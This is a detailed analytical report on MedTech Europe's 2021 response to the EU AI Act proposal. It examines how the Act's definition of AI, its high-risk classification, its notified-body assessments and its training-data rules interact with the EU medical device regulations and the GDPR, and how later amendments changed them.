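# MedTech Europe's response to the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

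## The 2021 proposal, the medical device rules and what MedTech Europe submitted

On 6 August 2021 MedTech Europe, the trade association of the European medical technology industry, responded to a public consultation on the AI Act proposal, COM(2021) 206, which the European Commission had published that April. The proposal set common rules for AI across the economy, from recruitment software to border control. Medical devices already had detailed EU legislation of their own, and the association's main concern was how the two sets of rules would fit together. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted an amended text as the AI Act in 2024, and the argument over how it should treat medical devices has continued since.

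### The association

MedTech Europe is based in Brussels and represents companies that make medical devices, diagnostic tests and digital health products. According to its *About us* page, two older associations formed it as an alliance in October 2012: EDMA, for makers of in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood or tissue), and Eucomed, for makers of other devices. Gaffney (2012), in *EDMA, Eucomed Join Together to Establish Industry Federation*, counted 25 national associations and 62 companies in Eucomed, and 22 national associations and more than 500 companies in EDMA.

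MedTech Europe says it now has more than 140 multinational corporations and more than 45 medical technology associations as members. Start-ups and smaller firms can join as research partners, though most are presumably represented in Brussels only through their national association. MedTech Europe says small and medium-sized firms make up most of the industry.

The European Commission put the European device market at about €170 billion in 2025, second only to that of the United States, and said the industry had more than 930,000 employees. MedTech Europe has a commercial interest in simpler rules for the industry, but the Commission also cites the association's *Facts & Figures* in its December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulations.

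### The medical device regulations

The Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745, the MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (2017/746, the IVDR) govern the sector. Both date from 2017 but applied only after long transition periods, the MDR from May 2021 and the IVDR from May 2022. When MedTech Europe wrote to the Commission in August 2021, its members had worked under the MDR for about ten weeks and were still preparing for the IVDR.

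A product, including software, counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* gives the examples of a program that supports doctors in prescribing and one that calculates an insulin dose, which a pump then delivers. Both are medical device software, the term for software with a medical purpose of its own, whether a company sells it alone or inside a physical device. A step counter for general fitness doesn't qualify because its purpose isn't medical.

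Each regulation sorts products into four classes by risk. The class determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For the lowest class, the manufacturer mostly does this itself. For the higher classes, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

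| Class | Typical product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | Sticking plaster | The manufacturer; a notified body only for certain aspects of sterile products, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments |
| MDR class IIa | Hearing aid | Notified body |
| MDR class IIb | X-ray machine | Notified body |
| MDR class III | Pacemaker | Notified body |
| IVDR class A | Sample tube | The manufacturer; a notified body only for the sterile aspects of sterile products |
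| IVDR class B | Home pregnancy test | Notified body |
| IVDR class C | Home blood sugar test | Notified body |
| IVDR class D | HIV test for donated blood | Notified body |

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets the risk class of software. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Software that monitors vital signs such as breathing or blood pressure is also in IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* therefore expects most devices that use machine learning to fall into class IIa or higher, and *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare*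 names IIa as the usual class for AI devices.

Manufacturers of devices in every class must compile technical documentation that shows how the product meets the requirements. According to MedTech Europe's response to an early Commission paper on AI legislation (MedTech Europe, 2020), this file holds the risk management plan, an analysis of benefits against risks, the design measures taken to reduce those risks, the results of verification and validation tests (including software tests) and the data from pre-clinical and clinical studies. After launch, the manufacturer adds what it learns from the product in use. It must keep the file for at least ten years after it places the last unit on the market, or at least fifteen years for implants.

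A quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for design, production and monitoring, supports the file. Developers typically follow the international standards ISO 14971 for risk management, IEC 62304 for the software life cycle and IEC 62366 for usability. A manufacturer that has completed the procedure affixes the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU. If it later changes the device, it must assess how the change affects safety and performance, and it must involve the notified body in significant changes to devices in the higher classes.

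The MDR's rules are not specific to AI. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, an October 2021 article, points out that neither the MDR nor its official guidance mentions machine learning, and welcomes the AI Act proposal as an extension of the MDR. MedTech Europe drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the MDR covers AI because it covers all software with a medical purpose.

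The two regulations have had critics of their own, and the Commission proposed in December 2025 to amend them. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, consider the changes well aimed on the whole but think they leave some problems of AI devices unsolved. (One of the co-authors works for Philips, a device manufacturer.)

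### The AI Act proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban uses that posed an unacceptable risk, including social scoring by public authorities, systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques and, with exceptions, live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places. High-risk systems could go on the market if they met a list of requirements. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots would have to do little more than make clear to people that they were dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems would face no new obligations, although the Commission hoped their makers would adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

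The proposal classed AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first was through Annex III, which listed sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Medicine was not one of the eight, and health care appeared only through software that dispatches emergency services. The second way, which covered medical devices, was through EU product law. An AI system was high-risk if it was a product under one of the laws in Annex II, or a safety component of such a product, and that law required an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health or safety.

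Annex II had two parts. Section A listed twelve laws built on the EU's common model for product safety, covering products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The MDR and IVDR were numbers 11 and 12. The high-risk requirements would apply directly to products under these laws, so a maker of diagnostic software would face them in the AI Act itself. Section B listed the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and ships. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the proposal would not apply directly to products such as aircraft and cars, but the Commission would have to take the AI requirements into account when it wrote further rules under those laws.

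The product laws listed in Annex II of the 2021 proposal are now in Annex I of the adopted Act. The legislators deleted the proposal's Annex I, which listed the programming techniques that counted as AI.

The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the European Commission's proposal. The "provider" must meet them, meaning the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For AI inside a medical device, the device manufacturer is the provider if the system is put on the market with the device and under the manufacturer's name.

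| Requirement | What the provider had to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Run a continuous process over the system's whole life; identify risks, including those from foreseeable misuse; reduce them by design; test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand; tell users what risk remains |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use training, validation and testing data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete"; examine them for bias; take account of the setting in which people will use the system |
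| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Draw up a file before sale on the system's logic, design choices, training data and tests, and keep it up to date |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Build the system so that it logs events automatically while it runs |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Make the output clear enough for users to interpret; supply instructions that state accuracy, known limits and performance for the people concerned |
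| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on it, overrule it and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each; protect the system against tampering with its training data and against inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead it |

Providers also needed a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a CE mark and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Much of this would be familiar to device manufacturers. The MDR is not as specific as the proposal on training data, automatic logs, bias or over-reliance.

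The Commission presented the listed requirements as modest. In the memorandum, it called them "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators" and said they came from its AI expert group's ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out in a pilot.

### The submissions of 2020 and 2021

MedTech Europe had taken part in that pilot, submitting *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare* in November 2019. The paper covers how the sector deals with the ethical questions in the guidelines. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and MedTech Europe commented on that too. The Commission then published an inception impact assessment, a short document that sets out the options for a future law and invites comments.

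The association's answer to this last document, dated 10 September 2020, is the clearest statement of what it wanted before there was a draft law. The Commission had sketched five options: no new law (option 0), guidance and industry-led measures (1), a voluntary label (2), mandatory requirements for some or all AI (3), or a combination (4). MedTech Europe thought that option 0, supplemented by guidance under option 1, might be enough for its own sector. It advised caution about a label, since the CE mark already served that purpose. It accepted that binding rules might suit high-risk AI in sectors without comprehensive legislation. If the Commission did write a general AI law, the association asked in particular that it explicitly exclude products under the MDR and IVDR, and that it define "high risk AI" as narrowly as possible because the device regulations had their own risk classes. The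 association wanted supervision of AI in devices to stay with the authorities and notified bodies that already knew the sector.

To support this, the association matched each risk in the Commission's paper to an existing device rule. Some matches are close, since the MDR and IVDR require cybersecurity, risk management and surveillance after sale, and official guidance on device cybersecurity had existed since 2019. Others are looser, such as the association's use of usability testing and clinical evaluation to answer the worry that AI is a "black box". Such tests can show that clinicians handle a program safely and that it performs well, but not why it flagged one scan and passed another. On systems that keep learning after sale, the association said that manufacturers must already control changes together with their notified bodies, but conceded that further guidance would be useful.

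MedTech Europe also overstated the existing rules when it claimed that all software with a medical purpose passes through "a rigorous certification system" before sale. That description is fair for software in class IIa and above, but manufacturers of class I software declare conformity on their own responsibility.

The Commission did not grant the exclusion, and its April 2021 proposal listed the MDR and IVDR in Annex II. In the summary of its August response, MedTech Europe (2021) did not repeat the request but asked the Commission to remove "misalignment" between the proposal and existing law. It supported a robust and clear framework in principle, welcomed a provision that would let providers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and acknowledged that the Commission did not intend duplication. It objected that the broad definition of AI, together with the risk classification,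 would make any medical device software a high-risk AI system; that manufacturers might need two notified bodies and two sets of technical documentation; and that the proposal gave too little legal ground for processing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, quoted further points from the feedback itself. The association called the risk classification a "clear deviation" from how regulators in Europe and elsewhere treat medical technology, doubted that enough notified bodies with AI expertise would be ready in time, and wanted a transition period of at least 48 months instead of the proposed 24.

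Other respondents disagreed about the proposal as a whole. MedTech Dive reported that business groups from Japan and Poland criticized it, while a European mapping industry association called it "a good start" and a group that campaigns for young people online praised parts of it as "ground-breaking".

On 9 September 2021 MedTech Europe published a short notice, *Feedback to the European Commission on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which summarised its response in three points: the definition, the fit with the MDR and IVDR, and the fit with the GDPR. In the notice, it also announced that it would take its case to policymakers in the Parliament and the Council, which then had the draft before them. It was still doing so in December 2022, when it published *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* (2022).

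## Whether the definition of AI made almost all medical software high-risk

The first objection in MedTech Europe's August 2021 response was that the broad definition of AI, combined with the risk classification, would make "any medical device software" high-risk, because a notified body has to assess most such software (MedTech Europe, 2021). The definition determined whether the proposal covered a program at all, and the classification determined whether the program's manufacturer had to meet the high-risk requirements. The Parliament and the Council later narrowed the definition, which largely resolved that part of the objection. They kept the classification rule for medical devices, and most devices that use AI are still high-risk.

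### From the definition to the notified body

Article 3(1) of the proposal, which the Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces, defined an AI system as software with two features. Its developers had used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and it could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people had set. Nearly every useful program has the second feature. The scope therefore depended on Annex I, which listed three groups of techniques:

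- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as knowledge bases, inference engines and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge in the form of explicit rules)
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Only the first group matches what most people now call AI. The second includes expert systems, which researchers were already building for medicine in the 1970s, and the third includes methods taught in introductory statistics courses. A program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, blood pressure and cholesterol typically uses a regression formula, which is a statistical approach. The program could therefore count as AI even if a doctor could do the same calculation with a pocket calculator. MedTech Dive quoted a senior research scientist at the Flatiron Institute,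 an American research centre, who called the definition "hopelessly vague" and objected in particular to the words "statistical approaches". The proposal would also have let the Commission add similar techniques to the list later.

Article 6(1) then classified the AI system as high-risk if it was a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body had to assess the device.

The last step in the argument is Rule 11 of the MDR, which puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, a classification that requires a notified body. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software that drives a physical device or influences its use falls into the same class as that device. If several rules apply, the strictest one takes precedence.

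Three programs show how these provisions worked together. The first calculates an insulin dose with a formula that its developers fixed in advance. The second is a neural network that looks for tumours in mammograms. The third is a communication aid for people who cannot speak. It uses machine learning to turn the symbols they pick on a screen into spoken sentences.

Under the 2021 text, the dose calculator was probably an AI system, because a set of medical rules is, on a broad reading, a logic- or knowledge-based approach. It was high-risk because it informs treatment, which puts it in class IIa or higher. An insulin overdose can kill, so a strict reading of Rule 11 would put it in class III. The mammogram reader was high-risk on any reading. The communication aid was also an AI system, but OpenRegulatory, a consultancy for medical software companies, reports that the revised EU guidance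 on software gives an app of this kind as an example of class I. The aid was not high-risk, because its manufacturer doesn't need a notified body.

### The software that was never high-risk

The association concluded that any medical software could be high-risk under Article 6(1), on the grounds that most of it needs a notified body. But even if most of it does, the rest, such as the communication aid, could not be high-risk under that article.

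Some medical software does fall within class I. Compensating for a disability, for example, is a medical purpose under the MDR, but it is neither diagnosis nor treatment. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, also concludes that some software belongs in the class. COCIR (2017), the trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, goes too far in reading Rule 11 to mean that "only software without medical purposes" can be in class I. Software without a medical purpose generally isn't a medical device, so this reading would leave the class almost empty. MedTech Europe could have used that argument to defend the word "any".

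The class does seem small. OpenRegulatory complained that the communication app was "not very relevant to the real world" and said the authorities should have chosen an example closer to the more than 50 medical apps in Germany's official directory. Developers of such apps want to know whether software that coaches a patient through back pain or insomnia counts as treatment, and the example of an app that reads symbols aloud doesn't help them much with that.

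MedTech Europe also expressly applied "any" to software that is a component of a hardware device. Under Article 6(1), such a component was high-risk only if it was a safety component. The 2021 proposal defined that term broadly enough to include a component whose failure would endanger someone's health or property, but not a feature that dims a scanner's display to save power.

Cepeda Zapata, Patil and colleagues also read the draft too broadly in *Analysis of the Classification of Medical Device Software in the AI Act*, a paper for a June 2023 workshop. They turned a Council draft from 2022 into a flow chart for manufacturers and concluded that stand-alone medical software with AI would always be at least high-risk. Their example was a symptom checker that its manufacturer had placed in class I. However, their flow chart omits the condition that the software must require a third-party assessment.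 With that condition included, a class I symptom checker is not high-risk. Under Rule 11 the app may well belong in class IIa because it informs a diagnosis, and it would then be high-risk after all. The omission suggests that the draft was hard to read, and it weakens the paper as support for the association's "any".

### High-risk AI in a medium-risk device

According to MedTech Dive, the association also argued that the proposal would put most healthcare uses of AI in the highest risk class, which would confuse regulators and add "unnecessary complexity" to the approval of devices. Device law usually sorts products into classes, four under the MDR and three under American law, and manufacturers' obligations increase with the class. Under the AI Act proposal, the makers of a class IIa program and a class III program would face the same requirements.

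The Commission had anticipated part of this in recital 31 of the proposal, which said that an AI system's high-risk status under the AI Act would not necessarily make the product high-risk under the law for its own sector. A class IIa medical device would therefore stay in class IIa. The recital gives the MDR and IVDR as the main example because they require outside assessment for medium-risk products as well as high-risk ones.

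National authorities have since confirmed this reading in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board, two bodies of member state representatives. According to the document, which the European Commission published on 19 June 2025, the device's class determines whether the AI is high-risk, but the AI Act does not affect the device's class.

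That should settle any fear that devices would move up a class. It does not answer the complaint about proportionality, and recital 31 confirms that "high-risk" would include products that the device rules treat as medium-risk. The threshold was not arbitrary, though, since it followed the MDR's own line between products that a manufacturer may assess alone and products that need third-party assessment. Providers could also consider a system's intended purpose when they applied the requirements, so a simple program would not need the same risk controls as a surgical robot.

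COCIR had already warned in 2017, however, that the MDR's Rule 11 classifies software by how severe a possible harm would be and disregards how probable it is, so a program's class may "not correlate well with the risk it poses". The Commission carried this weakness over into the AI Act by tying high-risk status to the MDR class.

### The narrower definition

The Council agreed its position on the proposal in December 2022. It deleted Annex I and limited the definition to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This removed the third group of techniques, which included statistical and optimisation methods.

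MedTech Europe acknowledged the change in a reaction dated 7 December 2022 but thought it was still unclear how the definition distinguished AI from traditional software. The Council had kept logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition, and the association saw a contradiction in the recitals. One recital excluded systems that carry out tasks automatically under rules written only by people, yet some of the Council's examples of AI often work with such rules. The association also objected that the Commission would have power to specify techniques after adoption, which would let it change the law's scope without enough input from those affected. It also wanted definitions of "risk" and "harm", which the draft used without explaining how severe a harm had to be.

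The adopted Act went further than the Council's text. The final Article 3(1), which MDCG quotes, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a neural network frozen before sale still counts. Under Recital 12, the definition should separate AI from simpler traditional software and should not cover systems based on rules that people alone have defined to execute operations automatically. The legislators also dropped the Commission's power to specify techniques and added a definition of "risk" in nearly the same words as the MDR, but did not define "harm".

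The contradiction that the association noticed in 2022 has not been fully resolved. Under recital 12, a system can also infer by applying logic to knowledge that people have encoded, and it is not obvious where fixed rules end and encoded knowledge begins. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, issued in February 2025, exclude basic data processing and simple statistical predictions, among other things. But they include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which use doctors' encoded knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. So a manufacturer cannot assume that software is outside the Act just because people wrote all of its rules. A single dosing formula is very probably outside the Act, but it probably covers a program that chains hundreds of medical rules together to suggest a diagnosis.

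The three programs from above come out as follows.

| Program | MDR class | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose calculator with a fixed formula | IIa or higher | Probably AI, and therefore high-risk | Probably not AI, and therefore outside the Act |
| Neural network that reads mammograms | IIa or higher | High-risk | High-risk |
| Communication aid that uses machine learning | I | AI, but not high-risk | AI, but not high-risk |

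Only the dose calculator's status under the AI Act has changed. It must still meet all of the MDR's requirements, and it becomes a high-risk AI system if its manufacturer replaces the formula with a model that learns from patients' glucose readings.

The Commission had a reasonable argument for a broad definition. A wrong insulin dose does the same damage whether a formula or a neural network produced it, and companies can evade a definition based on technique by describing their product differently. But the Commission justified many of the high-risk requirements by problems that a fixed formula doesn't have. The proposal's recitals on data and transparency deal with biased training data and with systems too opaque for people to understand. A formula has no training data, and anyone qualified can read it. MDCG later described the Act's purpose in a similar way, saying that the MDR and IVDR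 already address the general risks of medical software and that the AI Act adds requirements for risks specific to AI. If that is its purpose, the Act shouldn't cover ordinary software, and MedTech Europe was right about the definition.

MedTech Europe's members may have gained less than this suggests. The narrower definition helps manufacturers of rule-based and simple statistical software, but not manufacturers of machine-learning products, which are what most people mean by AI in medicine.

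### The high-risk test since adoption

The adopted Article 6(1) has the same two conditions as the 2021 version. A table in *MDCG 2025-6* applies them to each type of device, and the result depends entirely on whether a notified body is involved. Any AI system that is a device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device is in class IIa, IIb or III under the MDR, or in class B, C or D under the IVDR. Ordinary class I devices under the MDR and non-sterile class A devices under the IVDR are not high-risk.

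Some entries in the guidance's table are less predictable. Class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments meet the high-risk conditions, although the notified body checks only those aspects. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption do not meet them, whatever their function. A hospital that trains its own network to read mammograms can therefore stay outside this part of the high-risk rules, while a company that sells the same network cannot. The guidance is not legally binding, and the table is not exhaustive.

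The MDCG notes that the Act's bans on certain AI practices and its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, apply regardless of a device's class, so they also cover devices that are not high-risk. A device can also be high-risk because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. In 2021 the only health-related use on the list was dispatching emergency services, but the legislators added the triage of emergency patients. A triage program could therefore be high-risk even if it did not need a notified body.

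In May 2026 the Commission published its own interpretation, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), and took comments until 23 June. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the drafts do not go through individual types of device. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told Eglovitch that in his view the high-risk category covers "roughly Class IIa and above under the MDR, and most IVDs", but not simple class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves. His examples were an algorithm that analyses scans, which is a device in its own right, and AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump or controls a surgical robot, which is a safety component. This is close to what the association predicted in 2021, if "any" in its prediction is changed to "most"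 and software that no longer counts as AI is left out.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did make one change to the test itself. It amended the definition of a safety component because, according to its recitals, the old wording risked extending the high-risk category further than the risks justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its purpose.

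The law firm Taylor Wessing sees "welcome scope to exclude purely ancillary AI features" in this change. In an MRI scanner, for instance, a feature that helps staff schedule appointments should now fall outside the high-risk category. A feature that sharpens the images is harder to classify, because its manufacturer might call it performance optimisation, but an error could hide a tumour.

The change does not affect software that is itself a medical device. Article 6(1) covers the mammogram reader as a product, whether or not it is also a safety component. Taylor Wessing therefore expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to remain high-risk, with only a narrow group of self-certified products excluded. Manufacturers of high-risk devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year longer than under the original Act.

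A larger change could come from medical device law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), part of the MDR/IVDR revision, include amendments to Annex VIII of the MDR, which contains Rule 11. If legislators move some software from class IIa to class I, its manufacturers will no longer need a notified body, and any AI in it will stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if the AI Act itself doesn't change.

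## Whether manufacturers would face two assessments, conflicting data rules and too little time

A manufacturer of high-risk medical software has to prove that the software meets both the AI Act and the MDR or IVDR. In its August 2021 response, MedTech Europe warned that this could mean two certifications for one product, that privacy law would conflict with the requirements for training data, and that two years would not be long enough to prepare. The proposal already avoided most of the duplication, provided that enough notified bodies learned to assess AI, which is still uncertain. The legislators later relaxed the data requirements and gave device manufacturers four years to prepare, but they did not resolve the conflict with the GDPR.

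### Two notified bodies and two files

MedTech Europe, quoted by MedTech Dive, said it was "very possible" that a manufacturer would need a second notified body for the AI requirements if its first was designated under the MDR or IVDR but had no AI capabilities. The first body could, for example, assess a mammogram reader as a medical device but not judge the data used to train it. The manufacturer would then face "two separate technical documentation submissions, leading to two separate conformity assessments and certifications". In its own summary, MedTech Europe warned that such duplication could delay patients' access to new and fairly priced devices.

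Two provisions in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) were meant to prevent duplicate assessments. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer would follow the conformity assessment procedure of the MDR or IVDR, which would also cover the AI requirements. Under Article 11(2), it would draw up a single technical file containing the information required by both laws. The MDR bars a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies for the same procedure, so on paper one body would assess both sets of requirements.

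The single assessment would still be harder than the old one. Article 43(3) applied several points from Annex VII of the proposal, which gave the notified body access to the training and testing data and, where necessary, the source code. If the manufacturer's tests did not satisfy the notified body, the body had to run its own. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the manufacturer had to retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies would need staff who can evaluate datasets and neural networks, and a body that has spent decades assessing implants and X-ray machines may have few of them.

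The Commission therefore allowed a device notified body to check the AI requirements only if the authorities had examined its independence and AI competence when they designated it under the device regulations. Article 43(3) did not cover manufacturers whose notified body failed to meet this condition, and the association's scenario depends on that gap. Such a manufacturer could move to a qualified body or wait for its own to qualify, and would presumably try both before paying two bodies. A shortage of qualified bodies is therefore more likely to cause queues than double certificates, though the result for patients waiting for a new device would be much the same.

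The association's own demands were hard to reconcile. In 2021 it doubted that enough bodies with AI expertise would be ready in time. In its reaction to the Council's position, MedTech Europe (2022) objected that notified bodies would have to have their competence reviewed again. A further review does slow things down, but without one, manufacturers and patients have to trust that a body with long experience of pacemakers also understands machine learning.

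The adopted Act kept the single procedure, the single file and the condition. MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (March 2024) welcomed the single declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer declares that its product meets all the EU laws that apply to it. The association still wanted the Commission to confirm that one set of technical documentation would be enough, although Article 11(2) already required a single set. It had better grounds for complaining that the Act left unclear whether manufacturers could keep using their existing notified bodies.

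MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025) confirmed that manufacturers need only one technical file, citing Article 11(2) of the AI Act. It also confirmed that a device's class under the MDR or IVDR determines the assessment procedure, and that the notified body considers the AI requirements within that procedure. For devices in the middle risk classes, notified bodies review a representative sample of files, and the same sampling rules apply to devices with AI. MDCG strongly encouraged manufacturers to build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into their existing procedures.

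Manufacturers might also have had to duplicate their monitoring after sale. The Council's text let the Commission prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, and in 2022 MedTech Europe feared that manufacturers would have to keep a separate plan alongside their surveillance under the MDR or IVDR. The adopted Act required the Commission to lay down a template by February 2026. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Small firms could already use a simplified form for the AI part of the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

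One remaining difficulty concerns clinical studies, in which manufacturers test devices that do not yet have a CE mark. In March 2024 MedTech Europe worried that such a test might count as putting an AI system into service, so that a device would need a CE mark under the AI Act before the study meant to help it get one. MDCG replied that the Act does not apply to systems that are not yet on the market or in service, and that it allows clinical studies as a form of real-world testing. The Digital Omnibus has since extended the Act's article on such testing to medical devices. This makes it unlikely that a device would need a CE mark before its study, but the article allows testing only under certain conditions, and MedTech Europe had asked for an explicit exemption.

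Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system after sale requires a new conformity assessment. According to MDCG, this is a separate concept from a significant change under the device regulations, and the joint guidance leaves open how the two fit together until the Commission issues guidelines. A software update could therefore require a new assessment under one law and not the other. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specifies them in advance and the notified body assesses them at the start. Software that reads mammograms could then keep learning from new scans within the agreed limits.

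### The supply of notified bodies

According to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology association, 51 notified bodies were designated under the MDR in October 2025, and almost all of them could assess medical software. This is limited evidence of capacity to assess AI, because a designation for software does not show that a body can examine training data or test a neural network.

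Two months earlier, MedTech Europe's press release *One year of AI Act* (2025) had urged the Commission to confirm that existing notified bodies could carry out AI assessments. It also warned that some member states would miss the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council later said that late standards and the slow set-up of national governance and conformity assessment had made the burden heavier than they had expected. This supports the association's 2021 doubts about whether the system would be ready, but not its prediction of double certification.

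The Digital Omnibus tries to speed up the designation of notified bodies. A body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and the device regulations can make one application and go through one assessment, but only where the device regulations provide for such a procedure. Existing device bodies may assess AI in the meantime if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The new law also lists codes for types of AI technology, which will show what each body is qualified to assess. In March 2024 MedTech Europe wanted notified bodies to use their existing codes, but by August 2025 it was asking for AI-specific ones.

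Recital 18 describes the interim power of existing bodies as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which takes it to late January 2028. The high-risk requirements apply to devices only from 2 August 2028. On that reading, the power would end six months before the first compulsory assessments, although manufacturers could use it for early ones. The amended Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applications but no end date for the power. A body that applies in January 2028 and is still waiting for a decision that summer, when manufacturers most need certificates, may not know whether it can issue them.

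### Training data and the GDPR

Article 10 of the proposal required the data for high-risk systems to be, among other things, "relevant" and "representative". For software that reads mammograms, that would mean scans from women of different ages and ethnic groups, taken on different machines. These scans are health data, which the GDPR includes in its "special categories", along with genetic data and ethnic origin. Companies may process such data only under listed exceptions, such as a patient's explicit consent.

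Article 10(5) added a further exception, which allowed providers to process special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to monitor, detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A manufacturer could use patients' ethnic origin, for instance, to check whether its network missed more tumours in one group than in another. MedTech Europe supported this but pointed out that it covered only a small part of development. Under Recital 41, the proposal did not provide a general legal ground for processing personal data. The manufacturer could therefore rely on the AI Act to test its network for bias, but it needed another legal ground to train the network on patients' scans.

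In its September 2021 notice, MedTech Europe said that companies "may be unable to comply with the AI Act due to GDPR provisions". "Unable" is too strong as a general claim. The GDPR has exceptions for scientific research and for public health, and the public health exception expressly mentions the quality and safety of medical devices. The GDPR also does not apply to truly anonymous data. The need for representative patient data was not new either. MDCG notes that the MDR and IVDR already require manufacturers to evaluate a device with clinical data that represent its intended use.

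There is also a good reason to keep a general permission out of a product safety law, because it would have allowed any company with a high-risk system to use medical records for purposes that patients never expected. Still, the association had identified a real conflict between privacy and safety. The research and public health exceptions depend on EU or national law, so a company may be able to use hospital scans in one country but not in its neighbour. If it relies on consent instead, the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. Either way, privacy rules can make the dataset less representative, which can make the device less safe for the people missing from it.

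The same article also required data to be "free of errors and complete", which drew wider opposition. The *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), issued on 14 June by groups ranging from device manufacturers to health professionals and patient organisations, called this "neither practicable nor desirable" for testing under real-world conditions. The signatories said that datasets are often incomplete or inaccurate, and feared that the wording would discourage the use of data from everyday care. Error-free data can be undesirable because patients move during scans and hospital records have gaps, so a network trained only on perfect images may do badly in an ordinary clinic.

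The Commission probably did not intend to require perfect data. A recital of its proposal said that data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. But manufacturers and notified bodies have to apply the article, which had no such qualification.

The legislators softened the data requirements in the adopted Article 10. Data must still be relevant but need only be "sufficiently representative", and providers have to avoid errors and gaps only "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. In March 2024 MedTech Europe agreed that the new rules better reflected "the technological realities of training and validation". The change also eases the conflict with the GDPR a little, because a manufacturer that cannot obtain certain records may still be able to show that its dataset is representative enough. That argument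 will be weak if the missing records belong to a whole group of patients.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved the exception for bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened it. It had covered only providers of high-risk systems, and it now also covers providers of other AI systems and "deployers", the organisations that use AI. A hospital can now rely on it to check how a commercial mammogram reader performs on its own patients. The maker of a class I communication aid, which was never high-risk, can also use the exception for its own product. Providers can also use it to prepare before the high-risk requirements apply to them.

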